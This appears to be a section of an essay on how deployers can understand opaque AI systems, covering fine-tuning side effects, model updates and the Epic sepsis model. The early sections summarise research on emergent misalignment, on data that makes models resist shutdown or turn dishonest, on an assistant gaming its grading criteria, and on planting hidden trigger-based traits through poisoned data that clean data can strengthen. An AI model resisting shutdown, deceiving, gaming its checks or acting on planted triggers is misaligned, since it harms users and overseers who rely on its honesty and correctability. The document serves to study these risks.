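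Other researchers' results vary just as widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers at rates between 26.8 and 34.5 per cent in models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. A 2025 study by Dickson, summarised in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), found rates well under 1 per cent. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became misaligned on all three datasets. Even harmless training data can lead to misalignment. *Position* (2026) reports that 5.88 per cent of a model's coherent answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences.

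These studies used different models, questions and cut-offs, so their rates are not directly comparable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also concludes that the effect is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. An assessor who asks what fine-tuning would do therefore has to specify the model, the data and the measure of bad behaviour, because otherwise "a third of its answers will be misaligned" and "almost nothing will happen" could both be right.

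#### Can experts foresee the side effects?

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers such questions. Each participant read nine small datasets and guessed which of eight behaviours each dataset would produce in a model, such as resisting shutdown or talking as if it were the nineteenth century. One dataset was an attention check, which four of the 25 participants failed.

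In 63 per cent of 168 attempts, the other 21 researchers named a behaviour that the dataset did produce. Random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, because many datasets produced several of the behaviours. The researchers got about 22 more answers right than they would have by chance. They would have done slightly better by answering "resisting shutdown" every time, since 67 per cent of the datasets produced it.

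All of these datasets came from an automated search for surprising side effects, so experts would probably make better predictions about ordinary data. But ordinary data can have surprising effects too. Ye and colleagues mention a business-skills dataset that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which was discovered only after the model was in use. If a leading developer can miss a side effect of its own data, an insurer that fine-tunes a model on its old letters to customers could easily miss one too.

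The AI assistant GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86 per cent of Ye and colleagues' trials, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown". It could succeed in that test by naming any one effect. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, which asked whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would make a particular failing more common, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. There were equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, so GPT-5.6 Sol also had to recognise when an effect would not occur. It got 48.8 per cent right, about what guessing would achieve.

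Chen and colleagues then built a dedicated forecaster. An AI auditor reads the dataset and reports any corrupting patterns, and a second step scores how strongly and how broadly these push a model towards bad behaviour. A simple statistical model combines the scores with how common each failing usually is and how often the model already shows it. The forecaster was right 69.7 per cent of the time on unseen datasets and models. That is accurate enough to decide which data to examine more closely, but an assessor could not use the forecasts as an answer key, because nearly a third would be wrong.

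#### Adding good data to bad

Suppose the insurer learns that some of its training data are bad but cannot tell which. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding a lot of good data to dilute the bad data, as an engineer might suggest, can make the problem worse.

Clarke and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy trained on 5,000 of them never answered in German, although earlier research had shown that a model can pass on a trait to another copy of itself through data that show no sign of the trait. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. After training on both sets, the copy gave 72 per cent of its answers in German when the prompt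 mentioned Michael, and none when it did not.

A similar experiment produced harmful behaviour. The bad examples showed an assistant gaming the criteria for its work after being told that its only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on 970 of these, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time when given that instruction, compared with 4.3 per cent before training. When Clarke and colleagues replaced four-fifths of the bad examples with clean ones, leaving only 194, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent.

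The likely reason is contrast. If every list is for Michael, nothing in the data connects the German to his name rather than to lists of numbers in general. When the data also include clean lists for other people, his name distinguishes the German speaker's lists from the rest. Unrelated clean data do not provide this contrast, and the German disappeared when Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers.

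The experiments used small models and bad data that the researchers made themselves, so nobody knows how often this happens in practice. But they do show that "more good data can only help" is a bad answer to a structure question, even though it sounds like common sense.

### When the provider changes the model

Many deployers never train the models they use, but their providers retrain or replace them. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term *update opacity* for when users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's reasoning or behaviour. He imagines a doctor who sees two patients with the same symptoms and history, one before an update and one after. The system gives them different diagnoses, and the doctor cannot assume that the later diagnosis is right, because new training data sometimes make a model less accurate.

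Two copies of a system can also become different over time. If two hospitals each update their copy with their own patients' data, a doctor who works at both may get different diagnoses for identical patients. Someone who passed a what-if test at one hospital could fail the same test at the other.

Experience with a system can be a handicap for a time after an update. Hatherley cites experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2019) in which updates contradicted what people had learned about a system through use. The joint accuracy of people and system fell sharply, then recovered as people got used to the new version.

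The differences between models can be large. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer when it cannot answer a factual question correctly. In September 2026, it reported that this rate had fallen from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. By November, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59 per cent, so new versions do not always guess less.

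Among the leading models the firm tested in October and November, the rate ranged from that 59 per cent down to 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The models ran at different effort settings, which may explain part of the gap. At these rates, if an insurer's chatbot got 100 questions it couldn't answer correctly, it would make up answers to four of them using Gemini and 59 using the other model. A handler who had learned that Gemini nearly always admits when it doesn't know something would be badly wrong to expect the same of the other model.

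Hatherley discusses several remedies, including explanations that compare the old and new versions, a report with every update, and updates designed to stay compatible with what users expect. He thinks each has serious limitations or risks. A simpler precaution is a contract that lets the deployer keep the old version for a few weeks, so that it can run both versions on the same cases.

### What trials and interpretability can predict

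The case for structure questions is strongest where the deployer can make the change itself. It can run trials on a test copy, like those behind the insurer's answer key, without anyone understanding the weights. Someone who has seen twenty such trials may also learn to predict the result of the next one, which is technical understanding even if the model remains opaque to them.

But trials can miss rare effects. Clarke and colleagues' model seemed normal unless a prompt mentioned Michael. If one claim in 500 contained such a trigger, a trial on 400 randomly chosen claims would have a 45 per cent chance of including none. The insurer would then record "no change" in its answer key and give a mark to any handler who gave that answer.

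Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, are trying to predict some of these effects before training. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method that averages a model's internal activity over the proposed training data. The method then adds this average to the model's activity as it answers questions, before it is trained on that data, and records how the answers change. One dataset secretly gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a preference for pandas. The method predicted a rate of 23.2 per cent for this preference, and the rate after training was 63.4 per cent. Checks of the data's words and meaning had predicted no effect.

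The method correctly predicted the direction of the change but was badly wrong about its size. It would get credit on a test that asked only whether a behaviour would become more common, but an insurer would need to know whether a new bias would affect a quarter of its claims or nearly two-thirds. For a smaller model, the prediction took only 449 seconds of computing time, compared with 2,519 for the training itself. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on particular questions afterwards.

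This is progress on questions that nobody could answer before. But both methods need access to the model's internal activity, which a deployer of a closed model doesn't have. The model's provider would have to make the prediction and pass it on. Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretability tools did not help AI predictors foresee the effects of prompt changes, which is another reason not to expect too much yet.

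### Simplified models and the link to the world

Some philosophers think that people can understand an opaque model through a simpler model that stands in for it. For example, a short list of rules might imitate most of a credit model's decisions. Andrés Páez argued in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that such stand-ins can provide understanding even though they do not describe the original exactly. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher compared them to the idealised models of science. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract each other, but it helps people understand real gases because it leaves out details that usually make little difference.

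The comparison with the ideal gas law is a good answer to the complaint that an imperfect stand-in must be useless. However, physicists know roughly when the law fails, for instance when a gas is close to turning into a liquid. A loan officer with a list of rules usually doesn't know when the rules fail. The simplified copies in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' experiment could mislead people in this way.

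A stand-in for a trained model has another weakness when it comes to structure questions. It imitates the model as it is now, so it can help with changed inputs but not with retraining. For that, a deployer needs a stand-in for the training process. Clarke and colleagues offer one to explain their results. It gives the share *L* of the hidden trait that a model will show when a prompt contains the trigger:

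*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*꜀ is the number of clean ones, and *q* is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues set them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is about 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76 per cent, and adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3 per cent.

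A person who knew this formula could answer several what-if questions that common sense could not. But under the formula, *L* cannot exceed about 3 per cent without clean data, however many poisoned examples there are. When Clarke and colleagues trained another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, it answered Michael in German 74 per cent of the time in one run. They acknowledge that their formula does not explain this. The formula is a useful idealisation in Fleisher's sense, but it took an experiment to find out where it fails.

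In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that understanding is usually limited by *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is about, rather than by opacity. Doctors have good independent evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to skin cancer, so a model that classifies photographs of moles can help them understand the disease even if nobody can follow its calculations. Researchers learned much less from an equally opaque model meant to detect people's sexual orientation from their faces, because there was little evidence for the explanation they proposed.

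Sullivan is right that deployers often worry about the wrong thing. The insurer would gain more by checking whether claims with high scores are simple to settle than by studying a diagram of the network. But her argument is about using a model to understand something else, such as a disease. A hospital can't use evidence that moles are related to cancer to predict what its model will do after an update. Structure questions are about changing a model, and opacity matters more for that than for using one.

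### When there is no answer key

An assessor cannot mark a prediction right or wrong if nobody knows the answer, but can still learn something from it. What "I don't know" shows about the insurer's staff depends on why the answer is missing:

| Why there is no answer | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|
| The provider knows but has not told the insurer | "I don't know, but the provider should. I would ask for its test results." | A guess, or "nobody could know that" |
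| Nobody has tried the change | "Nobody knows yet. I would try it on a copy first and keep the old version." | A confident prediction |
| The result varies between training runs | A range, with a plan to check each new version | A single figure |

The good responses all admit ignorance, but they also require some technical understanding. An engineer has to know how training works to see that one run does not establish how the next will turn out. "I don't know" alone is less informative, because someone who has never thought about the system would say the same. It is clearly a failure when the engineer could have found the answer, for example by using scores in a spreadsheet to count how many more claims a lower threshold would put on the fast track.

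The assessor can use this difference to write questions that have an answer key. She could give the engineers a list of changes and ask them to sort it into four groups: changes whose effects they could look up, those whose effects they could test, those whose effects only the provider could tell them, and those whose effects nobody could predict. She could check the sorting with the provider and independent experts. The key would need regular revision, because a method like the one in *From Data to Behavior* may make some effects in the last group predictable.

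The assessor should not mark a confident prediction about an untried change as wrong just because she cannot check it. She can ask the engineer for reasons. If the engineer says that clean data always weaken the effect of bad data, Clarke and colleagues' experiments refute that general claim, although they do not show what would happen to the insurer's own model. She can also record the prediction and the engineer's stated confidence, then score the prediction when the provider next updates the model. Five predictions for each of four updates a year would give her 20 scored answers.

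De Jong and De Haro set the standard by the typical person in a role, so it would be unfair to fail an engineer for not knowing something that the model's own developers do not know. But the insurer still has to decide whether to install the update. If nobody can say what it will do, the manager who approves it should at least know how to detect a bad result and how to restore the old version.

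## Can a deployer tell whether a system suits its aim?

A manager who cannot say how retraining would change a model may still be able to judge whether the model suits the job. Appropriateness questions test this judgement. To answer them, a person must compare what the system delivers with what the organisation wants. In a learned system, the two can differ in ways an ordinary accuracy figure does not reveal.

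### What the model predicts

To train a model, developers need records of how past cases turned out. These records often lack the outcome the deployer cares about, so developers pick a recorded stand-in, called the *target*. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of courts that want to know which defendants will commit another crime. Nobody has a record of every crime, so developers often train models for this purpose on re-arrests.

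Suppose courts in two districts each release 1,000 people, and 200 in each district commit another crime. The police catch 60 per cent of them in the first district and 30 per cent in the second, so the records contain 120 and 60 re-arrests. A model trained on these records could correctly predict re-arrest rates of 12 and 6 per cent. People in the first district would then look twice as dangerous as people in the second, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. Checking the predictions against later arrests would only confirm that the model predicts re-arrests accurately. The problem is real, because, as Coston and colleagues note, research has found racial disparities in arrests even for crimes that different groups commit at similar rates.

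Coston and colleagues call a model *valid* if it predicts the quantity that people think it predicts. A partial check is whether its scores also predict a related outcome that the developers did not train it on. They cite a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which was trained to predict whether the authorities would remove a child from home. Children with higher scores were also more likely to need hospital treatment for an injury. This is some evidence that the scores reflect harm to children and not just the habits of officials, although the check doesn't cover harm that is never treated in a hospital.

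Even a valid prediction does little to advance the ultimate aim if nobody can act on it, as when a hospital knows which patients will be readmitted but cannot prevent the readmissions.

### Questions that researchers recommend

Coston and colleagues suggest that an organisation should ask at least three things before using a predictive model for important decisions. Can the organisation turn the decision into a prediction problem, with suitable data for the outcome and the inputs? Does the model fit the values of the people it affects? And does the organisation understand the longer-term consequences, including how the setting might change? They are wary of yes-or-no checklists, which tend to be written as if the organisation will deploy the system once it has ticked every box.

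Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, are more hostile. They criticise systems that use machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and then make decisions based on those predictions. According to a summary by Digital Government Hub, the recurring flaws they identify include mismatched targets, changes in the population, outcomes that are hard to predict, unequal effects on different groups, decisions that people cannot contest, and gaming. They found that their criticisms applied to every application they examined, and offer a rubric of 27 questions for challenging such systems.

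Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that people debating AI ethics too often assume the systems work. They classified the ways systems fail, including impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, breakdowns after release and exaggerated claims by vendors. The table shortens Coston and colleagues' questions and turns some of the failures described by the other two groups into questions.

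| Question | Based on | What-if question? |
|---|---|---|
| Do our records contain the outcome we want to predict? | Coston and colleagues | No |
| Does the model fit the values of the people it affects? | Coston and colleagues | No |
| If the setting changes, will the model still work? | Coston and colleagues | Yes |
| How well can anyone predict this outcome? | Wang, Kapoor and colleagues | No |
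| What if people learn how to get a better score? | Wang, Kapoor and colleagues | Yes |
| Can a person challenge a wrong decision? | Wang, Kapoor and colleagues | No |
| Is the task possible at all? | Raji and colleagues | No |
| What if the system receives inputs that its developers did not expect? | Raji and colleagues | Yes |
| Is the vendor's claim true? | Raji and colleagues | No |

Most of these are not what-if questions, and the ones about the target and the task should come first. If the target is wrong, it hardly matters how the model would cope with a change in the population. De Jong and De Haro's proposal is weak here, because a manager could reason well about new aims without ever checking whether the system serves the present one. An assessor can address this by asking what would happen if the organisation measured success differently, which turns a question about the target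 into a prediction that somebody can check.

Wang and colleagues want developers to have to show that a system is not harmful. This is fair for flaws that would appear wherever the system is used. But a developer cannot know in advance how its product will perform on each customer's cases, so the deployer has to gather some of the evidence itself.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model's direct aim was to warn staff of sepsis early, and its ultimate aim was to prevent deaths.

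Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC does not measure the share of sepsis cases the model will catch, but it is easy to misread that way. Tech Brew (2021), for example, reported Epic as claiming that the model could "accurately flag sepsis in patients 76% of the time".

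#### The 2021 validation

Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, from December 2018 to October 2019, and found an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent. That is about 22 a day, of which two or three involved sepsis. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67 per cent.

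Staff were already treating many of the cases the system caught. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis, or 7 per cent, had both triggered an alert and not received antibiotics in time.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came mainly from how Epic defined sepsis. As Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Billing practices differ between hospitals, and clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. Singh thinks this definition matters little to hospitals or patients, though he does not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

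Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked more closely at timing, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. In 85 per cent of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. When the researchers included every score up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria, and to 0.47 when they also excluded scores recorded after staff began to act. The model therefore did no better than chance before staff suspected sepsis. A likely reason is that its inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor who suspected sepsis could raise the score by treating it.

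#### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the original formula, a form of logistic regression, with a large set of decision trees, and let hospitals tune the model on their own past patients. Epic also trained the new model on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition of sepsis based on signs of infection and failing organs. By August 2025, according to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

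*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old. The threshold needed to catch that share of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had copied Emory's setting.

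The new target is better, but it is still a stand-in for sepsis. The study counted a patient as a Sepsis-3 case only if they had a culture taken and received antibiotics, so untreated sepsis was not counted. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order both, which helps create the case it predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the model look more accurate, although sepsis rates at the four systems did not change noticeably when the model was introduced.

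They did not measure whether the new model saves lives. The old one may have done some good despite its poor accuracy. In a randomised trial at one Cleveland hospital, published in 2022, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues sent the old model's warnings to emergency doctors and a pharmacist, and patients received antibiotics sooner. How well a system serves its ultimate aim depends partly on what people do with its output, which AUC doesn't measure.

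The new version's measured accuracy also depends on whether it is judged once per stay or hour by hour. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran it silently, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They first judged each stay by its highest score, counting only the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it. The AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. They then checked, hour by hour, whether a recent high score meant that sepsis would begin within the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

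When Wong and colleagues simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm can silence the warning that should come just before sepsis begins. The researchers recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts, and they may be right that staff could not cope otherwise, but a hospital should find out what muting does to the warnings it most needs.

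#### What a hospital could have asked before buying

| What if… | What the hospital would have needed | What researchers later found |
|---|---|---|
| we defined sepsis by clinical criteria instead of billing codes? | Epic's definition, and scores for past patients | An AUC of 0.63 at Michigan |
| we counted only warnings that came before staff acted? | Past scores and the times of orders | An AUC of 0.47 |
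| our patients were sicker than those Epic used? | Past scores, or results from a similar hospital | Worse performance with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions |
| we alerted staff at a score of 6? | A silent run for a few weeks | About 22 flagged patients a day, two or three with sepsis |
| every warning were correct? What would staff do differently? | Treatment times and conversations with staff | Little, in most cases, because treatment was often already under way |
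| Epic removed antibiotics from the inputs? | Epic's cooperation | Unclear, because Epic changed several things at once |

The finding about sicker patients comes from a comparison of nine hospitals described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Only the question about removing an input required access to the model itself. A hospital could have answered the others with its own records, a copy of Epic's definition, and permission to calculate scores before signing a contract. These questions are easier to think of now than they were in 2018. A buyer who did not know that antibiotics were among the inputs might not have thought to separate warnings that came before treatment from those that came after.

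### How many hospitals check

Most American hospitals now report testing their predictive AI models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey in which 71 per cent of hospitals said they used predictive AI in 2024. Of these, 82 per cent had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74 per cent for bias. Among hospitals using predictive AI, the share that had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63 per cent in 2023 to 71 per cent in 2024.

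A further 15 per cent did not know whether the hospital had evaluated any model for accuracy, which leaves only about 3 per cent that said it had not. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology, usually the chief information officer. If that person does not know whether anyone has tested the models, the hospital probably cannot say whether the models suit its aims. About half the hospitals did not respond, and those hospitals may well test less.

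Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports on an earlier study, in which 61 per cent of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent had done so for bias. Hospitals that used models to predict risks to inpatients were more likely to test them than hospitals that used them for billing or outpatient follow-up. Yet billing is the fastest-growing use. Chang and colleagues found that the share of AI-using hospitals using it for billing rose from 36 to 61 per cent in a year.

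None of these figures show what the hospitals tested the models against. If Michigan had included every score up to discharge, it would have found an AUC of 0.87 and concluded that the first sepsis model was better than Epic had promised. It could then have truthfully reported that it had evaluated the model locally for accuracy.

### Is it enough to know what a system can do?

De Jong and De Haro argue that people who debate a technology's effects on society mainly need functional understanding. To discuss whether a technology is desirable, they have to foresee what others might use it for, but they often don't need to know how it works inside or how to operate it. They must be able to imagine applications for themselves, so giving them a list of uses is not enough. The argument would also apply to a hospital board deciding whether to buy a model.

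They consider the objection that people without technical knowledge may overlook risks and limitations that appear only at a deeper level. They accept this and say that ideally other kinds of analysis should complement the discussion. But many people have no technical background, and for them functional understanding remains essential. Recognising its importance also opens the debate to more people.

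This reply is a good reason to let more people take part, but it does not answer the objection. Some people cannot easily acquire technical knowledge, but the risks they miss are just as large. A board that knew only that Epic's model gave early warning of sepsis, with an AUC of about 0.8, could have had a lively discussion about alarm fatigue and patient privacy without suspecting that the model often followed the doctors.

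However, the board did not need much technical knowledge to suspect this. It only needed to know the target and that the inputs included antibiotics. Anyone who works in a hospital can understand both facts without knowing what logistic regression is. So De Jong and De Haro are right that people can judge a technology without following its inner workings, as long as somebody tells them what the developers trained the model to predict, which inputs it uses and whose data it learned from. De Jong and De Haro class these facts as technical understanding, but explaining them takes about a minute.

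### Does opacity matter here?

Opacity seems to affect functional understanding less than it affects other forms of understanding. The first sepsis model used a fairly simple formula, but Epic kept it secret. The second is harder to follow even with full access, but it predicts sepsis better, so a hospital that picked the more transparent model would have got worse predictions.

An engineer can calculate from a crane's structure how much it will lift, and knows that a crane built to lift steel can also lift the same weight of concrete. But a hospital can only find out how well an opaque sepsis model works there by running it. The hospital's judgement that the model suits it is therefore only as good as the trial, and the Boston results show how far two reasonable trials of the same model on the same patients can disagree.

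Opacity also means that checking whether a system suits each new aim takes more work. Suppose the hospital wants to use the sepsis scores to decide who should get the last bed in intensive care. The trials measured whether patients developed sepsis, not whether they would benefit from intensive care, so the hospital would need a new trial. Outside knowledge can help it guess the result. For example, doctors know that low blood pressure is a sign of many dangerous conditions, so a score that depends heavily on it may be of some use in allocating the bed. This gives the hospital a reason to run the trial, but it can't replace the trial.

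Trials can also make a system look less capable than it is. A language model that fails a task with one prompt may succeed with another, so a deployer cannot rule out the model after trying only one prompt.

### When the answer depends on values

Even a perfect trial may not settle whether a system is suitable. Let *p* be the share of alerts that are correct, *b* the benefit of a correct alert and *c* the cost of a false one. The alerts do more good than harm if

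*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means that *b*/*c* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

In Tuttle and colleagues' count by hospital stay, 14.5 per cent of alerts were correct, so the model is worth using only if catching one case justifies about six false alarms. In their hour-by-hour count, 4 per cent were correct, so catching one case has to justify 24. A hospital that would accept ten false alarms per case would approve of the model on the first count and reject it on the second. A hospital with fewer nurses might accept only three and reject it on both. Even if the two hospitals agreed on every fact about the model, they would disagree about what a nurse's time is worth.

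The right threshold also depends on who receives the alerts. Epic said in response to the 2021 study that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hospitals may also have different aims. Federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates, so one hospital may buy a model mainly to improve its official figures and another to find patients whom its doctors miss.

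As with the insurer's fraud question, an assessor should therefore mark a manager on his reasons, not his verdict. If he expects the old model to catch three-quarters of sepsis cases at a threshold of 6, he is wrong. But if he knows the trial results and decides that ten false alarms are too many, the assessor should not mark him down just because she would have accepted twelve.
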